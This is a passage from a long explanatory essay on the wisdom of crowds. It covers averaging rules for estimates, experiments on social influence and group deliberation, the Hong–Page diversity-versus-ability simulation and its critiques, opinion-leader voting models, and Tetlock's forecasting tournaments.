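| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 4,000 |

The mean was too high every time, twice by a factor of more than 14. Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, and a guess can be too high by any amount but can't fall below zero. The median was closer on five of the six questions, but it was too low on all six, by more than half on three. Asking more students of the same kind would not have corrected that. These students probably knew much less about Swiss crime than Galton's butchers knew about oxen, and their averages were correspondingly worse.

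Lorenz and colleagues got better results from the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back. On a logarithmic scale, it was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer in 77% of cases, whereas the ordinary mean was closer on the ordinary scale in only 21%. But anyone who relies on a crowd has to choose the averaging rule before knowing the truth, and it is easy to find a rule afterwards that makes the crowd look accurate.

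The median has two other advantages. It is always at least as accurate as half the guesses, because if the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than any lower guess (and vice versa). Dietrich and List explain that it is also harder to manipulate. In the example with four guesses, the person who believes the answer is 130 can raise the mean from 105 to 115 by writing 170, but the median stays at 105.

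Dietrich and List also extend Condorcet's theorem to numerical estimates. If people judge independently, and each has less than a 50% chance of guessing too high and less than a 50% chance of guessing too low, the median guess becomes practically certain to be right as the group grows. If common evidence can mislead everyone at once, the median's reliability approaches a limit below certainty, as the majority's does in yes-or-no votes.

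Another problem arises when the quantities are linked. In one of their examples, three economists estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each economist's figures are consistent, but the median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Using means instead of medians doesn't avoid the problem here. Similarly, if a public set taxes, spending and borrowing by three separate medians, the figures could fail to add up. The group can instead combine only the basic estimates and calculate the rest from them, but somebody has to decide which estimates are basic, and that decision can change the result.

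### How much averaging gains in practice

Galton's ox is a single contest, and people are more likely to retell a crowd's successes than its failures. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) examines 15,455 contests from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of professional forecasters. A typical contest had about 35 economists. Their mean forecast was off by 20% on average, compared with about 22% for a forecaster picked at random. The mean beat most participants in 67% of contests but beat all of them in only 1.5%. The median beat all of them in 2.6%.

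Reia and Fontanari had found nearly the same pattern in 8,650 forecasts from the survey. To see what perfect cancellation would produce, they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose errors scattered independently around the truth. The average of each simulated crowd beat most of its members in 99.8% of forecasts, compared with 66.8% for the real economists. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the economists shared errors, as the imagined panel of 2007 did.

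Both papers conclude that selective attention explains most of the crowd's reputation for accuracy. That seems right for the more miraculous claims. Lay crowds also vary in accuracy. In three earlier contests, the mean guess was off by 1.8% for the length of a paper strip, 16.5% for the number of sweets in a jar and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book.

Still, someone who can't tell which economist to trust does well to average all their forecasts, even if the gain is small. The winners of the economists' contests missed by only 15% on average, but nobody knew beforehand who would win. The average forecast also did much better than a standard statistical forecasting model, which missed by 31%. These crowds consisted of professionals, though, so their record doesn't show whether lay people could match an expert.

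### When people see one another's guesses

Voters do not form their opinions in isolation. Lorenz and colleagues tested how a crowd's accuracy changes when its members influence one another. In each of twelve sessions, twelve students sat in separate cubicles and answered every question five times, earning money for answers close to the truth. On two questions they learned nothing about the other students' answers, on two they saw the average from the previous round, and on the other two they saw everyone's answers.

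When students saw others' answers, their own converged strongly and they became more confident, but the group's collective error barely changed. The error identity, applied to the logarithms of the guesses, implies that if the variance falls and the collective error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen, so the students did learn from one another. The danger is greater for a government that asks such a group for advice, because close agreement on a wrong figure looks like strong evidence.

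When people move their guesses closer together, the crowd's mean can stay the same, improve or get worse. If the people who guessed 80, 90, 120 and 130 all move halfway towards their mean of 105, their guesses become 92.5, 97.5, 112.5 and 117.5, and the mean is still 105. If the most accurate person, who guessed 90, doesn't move while the others do, the mean falls to about 103, which is closer to the true value. If everyone instead moves halfway towards the person who guessed 130, the mean rises to 117.5 and takes on much of that person's error.

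Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this difference online. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts; a centralised one, where some members had far more influence than others; or a control group, whose members revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. The tasks were like trivia questions, such as estimating the number of gumballs in a jar. In the decentralised networks, seeing others' estimates made the average more accurate. In the centralised ones, the group's accuracy depended on whether the central people were accurate, as Becker explains in a 2018 dissertation of the same title. The improvement makes sense if people with better estimates tend to revise them less, as in the second version of the example.

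Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. This may explain part of the disagreement between the experiments. On questions like the Swiss ones, where the ordinary mean is less accurate than most individual guesses, following one person chosen at random would often be more accurate than averaging.

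It also matters whether everyone receives the same false information. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) put 600 people into groups of four and had them estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Participants saw an accurate thermometer but had been told it might be wrong. From the second round, they also saw one another's previous estimates. In some groups, the software distorted these estimates separately for each reader. In others, it distorted them before display, so several people could see the same false figure. Groups with these shared distortions spent more rounds clustered around a wrong temperature, even though the distortions were the same size in both conditions. People who had all seen the same false figure could mistake it for common knowledge.

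### Small groups that talk

Participants in these experiments exchanged numbers but could not give reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people discuss the questions. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on an answer to each. Finally, they answered all eight again on their own.

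The analysis used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. Averaging 1,400 guesses removes most of the random error, so most of the remaining error must be shared. Four groups could nearly halve it only if discussion had corrected some of that shared error. On the questions that people had not discussed, the crowd's error fell by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the gain.

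Navajas and colleagues compared the groups' answers with seven rules for turning members' guesses into one answer, including taking the median and following the most confident member. The groups beat all seven, which suggests they did more than ignore extreme guesses, as a median does. Discussion brought the guesses within each group closer together, as in Zurich, but it made the groups differ more from one another. Because the groups talked separately, one group's mistake could not spread to the others, and averaging across groups could still cancel it. A single discussion among all 5,180 people would not have had this protection.

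In a follow-up on what groups did in their minute of talk, 100 students mostly said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together, but people are not always reliable judges of how they reached a decision. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, therefore recorded the discussions. They first had 500 people answer similar questions in online chatrooms, in groups of four with up to five minutes per question. The groups' agreed answers had about 39% less error than the averages of their members' first guesses. Groups did better when they broke the problem into parts, for example by picturing the Eiffel Tower as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high, which gives 350 metres, 26 more than its actual height. Groups that mainly traded and combined their first guesses did worse.

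A second study, with 240 people, tested whether the method caused the improvement. Half of the groups were told to break the problem down, and the other half to share their first guesses and combine them. The groups told to break the problem down were slightly more accurate. The main test was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the confidence interval for the size of the effect included zero. In a third study, 160 people all used the method, half in groups and half alone, and those in groups ended up closer to the truth. This may be because people in groups more often wrote in the chat that a figure was too high or too low, and such corrections tended to be followed by smaller errors.

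Discussion can therefore expose a shared error, as it did when the lock-keeper pointed out the faulty gauge. Errors are easier to find in an estimate built from parts, since a person who has no idea how tall the tower is may still know that a storey is not ten metres high. People who see only a final number can move towards it or away from it, but they can't find the mistake in it. All of these experiments used questions with a definite numerical answer, and none gave participants a reason to want a particular answer. The cost of a storm barrier is roughly this kind of question, unless someone in the discussion has a stake in the answer, as the contractor would.

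## The Hong–Page simulation: a varied team against the best individuals

Each entrant in Galton's contest handed in a finished answer, but people who solve a problem together can also improve one another's imperfect solutions. Hong and Page (2004) simulated this kind of teamwork in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They found that a randomly drawn team usually did better than a team of the searchers who did best individually, and summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". Landemore made the result one of her main arguments for democracy.

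### Searching on a ring

The model has 2,000 positions in a ring. Each position represents one possible solution, such as a design for the storm barrier, and has a random value between 0 and 100 that is unrelated to its neighbours' values. A searcher is a list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12, in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible searchers. A searcher takes the first number on its list, checks the position that many steps ahead, and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries the second number, the third, the first again and so on, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting positions.

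In a team, one member searches until it is stuck, and the next continues from there. After the last member's turn, the first tries again. The team stops when no member can find a higher value. Its score is also an average over all starting positions.

A smaller ring with twelve positions, like a clock face, is enough to follow a search by hand:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
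|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 30 | 55 | 42 | 61 | 18 | 70 | 25 | 48 | 83 | 12 | 37 | 95 |

Suppose searcher A has the list (1, 3) and searcher B the list (2, 5). A starts at position 1 and moves one step to position 2, which has a value of 55. From there A can reach only position 3 (42) and position 5 (18), both lower, so A is stuck. B takes over, moves two steps to position 4 (61) and then five steps to position 9 (83), and gets stuck there. A can now move three steps to position 12, which has the highest value on the ring.

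If we replace B with searcher C, whose list is (3, 1), the team does much worse. From position 2, C checks positions 5 and 3, just as A did, and the team stops at 55. Two searchers whose lists have the same steps in a different order always get stuck at the same positions.

### Why the random team won

Hong and Page compared the two kinds of team under three settings, with 50 trials of each:

| Team size | Largest step | Best individuals | Random team |
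|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random team's advantage is small but consistent. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation on 1,000 rings with teams of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The random team averaged 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the team of the best individuals, and won on 97.6% of the rings.

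The best searchers on a ring tend to be nearly identical. On one of Grim and colleagues' rings, all nine of the top lists contained the steps 4 and 12, and the whole team had only five different step sizes. Nine random lists contain, on average, about eleven of the twelve possible step sizes. A team gets stuck at any position that is worth more than every position its steps can reach. With five step sizes, the team compares six positions, each equally likely to have the highest value, so it gets stuck at about one position in six. With eleven step sizes, it gets stuck at about one in twelve, so the team of the best has about twice as many places to get stuck. Its disadvantage was smaller in teams of twenty, where the best individuals were more varied.

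The searchers also differed little in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best of the 1,320 scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Choosing the best individuals could raise the average score of a team's members by only a point or two, so a modest gain in variety was enough to outweigh it.

### The theorem and Thompson's critique

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulation. It assumes a finite set of solutions, one of which is the best, and searchers who all value the solutions alike. It also assumes that no searcher ends up with a worse solution than it started with, or can improve its result by searching again from where it stopped. No searcher finds the best solution from every starting point, but whenever the current solution is not the best, at least one searcher in the population can improve on it. One searcher has a higher average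 score than any other. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, there is some team size, and some larger number of candidates, for which a randomly drawn team does better than a team of the same size made up of the best candidates.

The proof relies on both the teams and the pool of candidates being large. A large enough random team contains every kind of searcher, so it can keep improving until it reaches the best solution. The pool is so large that it includes enough copies of the single best searcher to fill the team of top individuals. These copies all get stuck at the same points, so together they do no better than one of them.

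In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacks both the theorem and the simulation. She illustrates the proof with six searchers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 throws, the best searcher's face will come up far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one searcher. The theorem then reduces to the claim that six searchers who always succeed together do better than one who sometimes fails. An employer can learn nothing from this about choosing among real applicants, who do not come in identical copies. Ten people painting a house would divide up the work instead of all painting the same wall, as ten copies of one algorithm would.

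Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as stated. If two solutions can have the same value, a searcher might just move from one to the other, so the team never improves. Ruling out ties easily fixes this, and Grim and colleagues point out that Page had already added a sufficient condition in a 2007 book. The mismatch between the theorem and the simulation is harder to fix. About one position in thirteen on the ring is worth more than all twelve positions ahead of it, and all 1,320 searchers get stuck there. The theorem requires that some searcher can always make progress, so it cannot explain why the random team won.

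Thompson objected that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. Teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team. Grim and colleagues persuasively reply that this measure compares lists of step sizes place by place, so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different even though searchers using them get stuck at the same positions. When Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many step sizes as possible, those teams beat the random ones. Variety does seem to explain the result, provided we measure the kind that helps a team get unstuck.

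Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, again criticises the theorem. The theorem's random team, once large enough, always contains the best searcher and always reaches the right answer unanimously, which is hard to believe of any real assembly. Romaniega gives an example with three searchers and four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best searcher can get from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*. The second can only get from *b* to *c*, and the third only from *a* to *b*.

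In this example, the two weaker searchers together outperform the best one. Romaniega wrongly says that no team without the best searcher could do this. The best searcher averages 3/4 alone. The weaker ones average 11/16 each, but together they can get from *a* to *c*, which raises their average to 13/16. They do this without copies of any searcher, even though they never find *d* unless they start there. The example therefore supports the claim that variety can make up for ability, but it gives no reason to think that it usually does.

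### Smoother problems

On a random ring, a high score is mostly luck. Grim and colleagues argue that we should not call the best searchers experts, because an expert must also do well on new problems of the same kind. Someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should be able to judge next year's. But a searcher's score on one random ring barely predicts its score on another.

Many real problems are smoother. A storm barrier that is ten centimetres higher costs slightly more and protects slightly more homes, so similar designs have similar values. To model this, Grim and colleagues gave random values to only some positions and set the values in between along straight lines. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random positions. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of the same paper, reports that the correlation between searchers'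 scores on two rings was 0.16 without smoothing, 0.89 at a factor of 1 and 0.96 at a factor of 2. With smoothing, certain steps were useful on nearly every ring. A step of 1 helps a searcher climb a slope, for example, and a step of 12 can carry it across a valley.

With steps of up to 12, the random team kept its advantage only up to a smoothing factor of about 4, roughly where ability began to resemble expertise. Above that, the team of the best did slightly better. At a factor of 6, it scored 0.760 and the random team scored 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

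Other changes favoured variety again. The random team regained the lead at a smoothing factor of 8 when steps could be as large as 24. As a rough rule, it won when the largest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. It also did better when all members searched from the same position at once and the team moved to the best position anyone had found. Hong and Page had reported that searching this way made no difference.

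Mixed teams often did best. When members took turns on fairly smooth rings, the best teams of nine had seven or eight top performers and one or two random members. When they searched at the same time, three or four top performers were enough. For the barrier, this suggests that the panel of engineers should include some people with different approaches, but the right number depends on features of the problem that nobody has measured. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

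### From a varied team to everyone

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore uses the result to argue for including everyone. If variety matters more than individual ability in solving problems, and larger groups tend to be more varied, then a group that includes everyone should do better than a select few. Nobody knows beforehand which approach a new problem will require, so a group that admits only those who look most able may leave out the person whose approach is needed. Her argument therefore doesn't assume that every citizen has something useful to say about every problem. Millions of people cannot hold one discussion, but a smaller body chosen by lot could keep much of their variety. She recommends deliberation for finding solutions and majority rule for predicting which of two options will turn out better.

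The argument from uncertainty is reasonable, but the simulation supports a weaker claim than Landemore needs. The random team is drawn from a pool of able searchers. A position chosen at random is worth 50 on average, and even the worst searcher in Hong and Page's run raised this to 84.3. No searcher in the pool is uninformed, misled or likely to make matters worse. When Page recommended seeking difference in hiring, he added the condition that the applicants "are all smart". A country cannot impose that condition on its citizens without excluding some of them, which is what epistocrats propose.

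Including everyone is also harmless in the model, because extra members take up no time and the team ignores their failures, but it isn't necessary. Four searchers with the lists (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6), (7, 8, 9) and (10, 11, 12) have all twelve steps between them, so they get stuck only where all 1,320 would. If we knew which approaches mattered, we could choose a small, varied panel of experts. If we don't, drawing members by lot is a sensible way to get variety, but this supports using a random sample of able people, not asking the whole population. A sample that mirrors the population by age or region doesn't necessarily contain the methods that a problem requires. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (2018) warns that confusing different kinds of diversity in this way leads to unjustified inferences.

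More seriously, the team must recognise a better answer when it sees one, and the model assumes that every searcher reads every value correctly. Suppose that on the small ring B wrongly thinks position 4 is worth 40 instead of 61. B then stays at position 2, where A is also stuck, and the team finishes with 55 instead of 95. A member who overrated a bad solution could even move the team to a worse position, which the model rules out.

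Good solutions to some problems are easy to recognise. People who cannot design a floodgate can still see whether a working model leaks. But voters may be unable to tell which of two flood forecasts is better, even after an engineer has explained both. *The more the merrier?* (2018), a study of groups whose members worked separately, found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems in which a right answer is hard to demonstrate. And if the hill farmers and the coastal villagers want different things from the barrier, a change that helps one group may harm the other. A varied group then has more proposals but no agreed way to choose between them.

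### Following an opinion leader

People who can't judge the proposals may follow a newspaper, a party or a well-known commentator. Since 1989, researchers on Condorcet's theorem have modelled this with an opinion leader who does not vote, but whose view each voter adopts with probability π. Suppose there are two options and voters are right 60% of the time when they judge for themselves. If the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.6(1 − π), which is less than one half once π exceeds one sixth. The majority in a large electorate is then almost certain to agree with the leader, right or wrong, so it is no more reliable than the leader alone.

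*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge 2025) uses such a leader to extend the comparison of diversity and ability to voting. Voters may approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. A group is more able if its members, when judging for themselves, have a larger Δp, the difference between the average probability that they approve the correct option and the probability that they approve any wrong one. A group is more diverse if its members follow the leader less, so that π is lower. Diversity here is therefore a form of the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, not a variety of methods.

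Karge derives the threshold for a leader who is always wrong. In the worst case, the correct option's expected lead over a wrong one, per voter, is

L = Δp(1 − π) − π,

because voters who judge for themselves add to the lead and followers subtract from it. If one group's margin is larger by λ, its lead increases by λ(1 − π). If the other group is instead less likely to follow the leader by ε, its lead increases by ε(1 + Δp). Diversity is worth at least as much as ability when

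ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(1 + Δp).

Karge's example has 100 voters and five options, with a margin Δp of 0.5 and a chance π of 20% that a voter follows the leader. Suppose one group raises its margin to 0.6. The threshold is then 0.1 × 0.8/1.5, or about 0.053, so another group does equally well if it reduces π from 20% to about 14.7%. With *n* voters and *m* options, the success rate is at least 1 − (m − 1)e^(−nL²/2). This lower bound is 46% for the original group and 92% for either improved group. If a group instead halves π to 10%, the bound rises to 99%.

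These are guaranteed minimums, and a group's actual success rate may be much higher. For example, suppose members of the original group, when they judge for themselves, approve the correct option 75% of the time and each wrong one 25% of the time, independently. Even if the leader always backs all four wrong options, the group chooses correctly about 98% of the time, compared with the guaranteed 46%. A group with a higher guarantee therefore isn't necessarily right more often. The assumption that the leader is always wrong also favours diversity, since people who know little may do better by following someone who is usually right.

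A mistaken leader can do damage with very few followers when the electorate is large and its voters are only slightly better than chance. Karge considers half a million voters who each have a 1% chance of following the leader and otherwise judge correctly 50.5% of the time. If the leader is wrong, each voter's chance of being right falls to just under 50%, and the result is close to a coin toss.

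## The American intelligence forecasting tournament: crowds against experts

Whether people should follow an opinion leader depends on how often the leader is right. Hardly anyone had checked how often political experts were right until the American psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years doing so. He recruited about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, each question typically had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10. They made about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a figure of more than 82,000, probably because it counts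 the three ratings separately.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If governments win 60% of elections, someone who gives the government a 60% chance before every election is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all between wins and losses.

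The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. As Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recount in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the experts' style of thinking explained who did better, while qualifications and access to classified information did not. Those Tetlock called "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than chance, and the "foxes", who drew on many sources and often changed direction in their reasoning, did modestly better. Gardner and Tetlock think political knowledge beyond roughly that of an attentive reader of a good newspaper doesn't improve forecasts.

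Tetlock's results give little support to the claim that lay people judge better than experts. The economist Bryan Caplan points out on Econlib (2007) that the study's one major comparison with lay people used psychology students at Berkeley, who did far worse than the experts and also worse than chance. Sutherland (2008), in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, nevertheless cites the results in arguing that randomly chosen citizens would judge better than experts.

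Caplan had also objected, on Econlib (2005), that Tetlock left out questions experts would find too easy. Experts may do much better on matters they agree about, but we can't learn how much better from a study that omits those questions. Tetlock's results are best read as a warning about confident experts on disputed questions. The results also concern individuals working alone, and his next project tested whether people could do better together.

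### Scoring a forecast

That project used the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. For each possible outcome, we take the difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for an outcome that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. We then square the differences and add them up. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.

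If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Scores range from 0, the best, to 2, the worst. A person who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so, but a worse score of 0.60 by saying it is certain. Because the score is a squared error, the identity from Galton's ox also applies, so a crowd's average forecast can never score worse than its members do on average.

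### The tournament and its volunteers

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

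*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers until a question closed.

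The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and started with 2,246. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. They were paid $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, but leader boards showed who was doing best.

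In the first year, the project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module of about 45 minutes. The more effective of two versions taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to guard against overconfidence. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts, to discuss the questions in online teams, or to trade in a prediction market. Untrained people working alone served as the control group. These were the average Brier scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

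| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, the control group did only a little better than someone who always says 50%. Midway through the time a question was open, training reduced the error scores of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork reduced error scores by 18% without training and by 28% with it.

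The teams' success counts against the view that crowds are wise only when their members stay apart. In the first year, people who saw others' forecasts did better than those who worked in isolation, and people in teams did better still. Team members could share news articles and criticise one another's reasons, whereas the Zurich students had seen only numbers. But these scores measure individuals, who can all improve while their errors become more alike. Tetlock's estimate that ordinary teams beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by about 10%, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, is better evidence that discussion helped the group as a whole.

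Teams could still be wrong together. One question, which opened in September 2011, asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such events, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the control group's 1.31. Their score corresponds to a forecast of about 15%. That may have been reasonable, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. The tournament therefore needed many questions to separate skill from luck.

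### Why the average should be bolder

The project also improved how it combined forecasts. Its best algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing.

Pushing the average forecast further from 50% makes sense when forecasters know different things, even though it looks overconfident. Suppose an election seems evenly balanced until one forecaster sees a private poll and another hears that the opposition is about to split. Each clue alone would justify a 70% probability that the government will win, so both forecasters say 70%, and their average is 70%. But someone with both clues would be more confident. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so if the clues are independent given the result, together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. By answering 84% instead of 70%,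 the group would improve its expected Brier score from 0.30 to 0.26.

If *p* is the average forecast, a simple version of the correction replaces the odds p/(1 − p) with

(p/(1 − p))ᵃ.

For *n* people who start from even odds and hold equally strong, entirely separate clues, the right value of *a* is *n*. If they have all seen the same poll, the right value is 1, and any higher value makes the forecast too confident. Real groups usually fall in between.

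Squaring the odds can also move the average forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose an event usually happens 20% of the time, and each of two separate clues raises its probability to 30%. Someone with both clues should say about 42%. But squaring the odds of an average forecast of 30% would lower it to about 16%, because the formula moves forecasts away from 50% rather than from the usual frequency. Forecasters therefore need a large set of past questions to find out how far to adjust the average, and a correction that suits one set of questions may be wrong for another.

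Extremizing would not help an ordinary majority vote. It never moves a probability across 50%, so a group that only has to say yes or no gives the same answer. It matters when a decision depends on how likely an event is, for example if a government should build the storm barrier even when a disastrous surge has only a 10% chance.

### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, in five elite teams. In the second year, these "superforecasters" beat every other group by a wide margin. In the middle two weeks of a question, their average score was 0.19, compared with 0.39 for the control group (lower is better). If they had only been lucky in the first year, their scores should have moved back towards the average in the second.

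Talent was probably not the only reason the superforecasters did better. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question and answered about 95 questions each, compared with 1.6 forecasts and 61 questions for members of regular teams. They also worked with other top performers. Because the project changed all of this at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right people and how much from their teammates or the time they spent.

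Tetlock estimated, as quoted by AI Impacts, that prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and that superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Markets reward people for knowing something others don't, but they need enough active traders.

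### How solid is the victory over the analysts?

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. This became the best-known claim about superforecasters, and people usually repeated it as a story of amateurs beating professionals.

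The comparison behind this claim used a prediction market that the intelligence agencies had set up on their classified network in 2010, where analysts traded for points. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of the company Good Judgment confirm. But that method combined ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, so the result doesn't show how superforecasters alone compare with analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also note that fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, and they don't know what data he had seen.

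Staff of the consultancy Arb Research, some writing under forum names, explain in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) that the two sides had combined their forecasts in different ways. The project used its weighted and extremized average, which Goldstein's team had picked out afterwards as the most accurate of many, while the analysts used a market that seems to have had little trading. When volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

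So the 34.7% probably owes more to the method of aggregation than to better judgement by the volunteers. Still, it is remarkable that volunteers using public information matched analysts with access to secrets when both used a market. But we don't know whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. In a comment on the review, a forecasting researcher gives the example of a specialist in the Horn of Africa trying to predict the price of the rouble. In their review, technicalities and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

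A comparison with the analysts' ordinary work is harder still. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that the agencies do not systematically score their own estimates. These often use phrases such as "likely", which nobody can score until someone turns them into numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, asked five analysts to read intelligence reports and state the probabilities they implied. The analysts' market was more accurate than these figures, with an average Brier score of 0.188 against 0.252. (The questions differed from the tournament's, so these scores can't be compared with the ones above.)

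Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found a serious problem with this study. The five readers wrote down their own forecasts before opening the reports, and they tended to interpret the reports in line with what they already believed. The reports also appeared more accurate when the readers were better forecasters. The readers' own first forecasts, made alone, scored 0.194, practically the same as the market. The study therefore doesn't show that the reports were poor or that the market owed its accuracy to the crowd.

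The agencies made little use of either method. The classified market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it, and its funding ended in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. They found signs of bureaucratic politics, such as a lack of professional incentives to use the forecasts, in 60% of the interviews, and little interest in numerical probabilities among decision-makers in 56%. People who have built careers on their expertise may also dislike crowd forecasts because a senior analyst's opinion gets no extra weight.

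### What separates these crowds from an electorate

The claim that many uninformed people can beat experts goes beyond what the tournament showed. Its forecasters were volunteers, and they all had degrees. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the forecasters it studied as above average in both intelligence and political knowledge. Forecasters could skip questions they knew nothing about. They also received regular scores, which let them discover and reduce their overconfidence.

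Voters get almost none of this feedback. They cast one vote on a bundle of issues and never learn their score. Often nobody could calculate one, because nobody sees what the loser would have done. A forecaster who was wrong about Berlusconi found out on 1 January. Someone who voted against the storm barrier may wait thirty years for a surge, and a single surge is weak evidence of how likely surges are.

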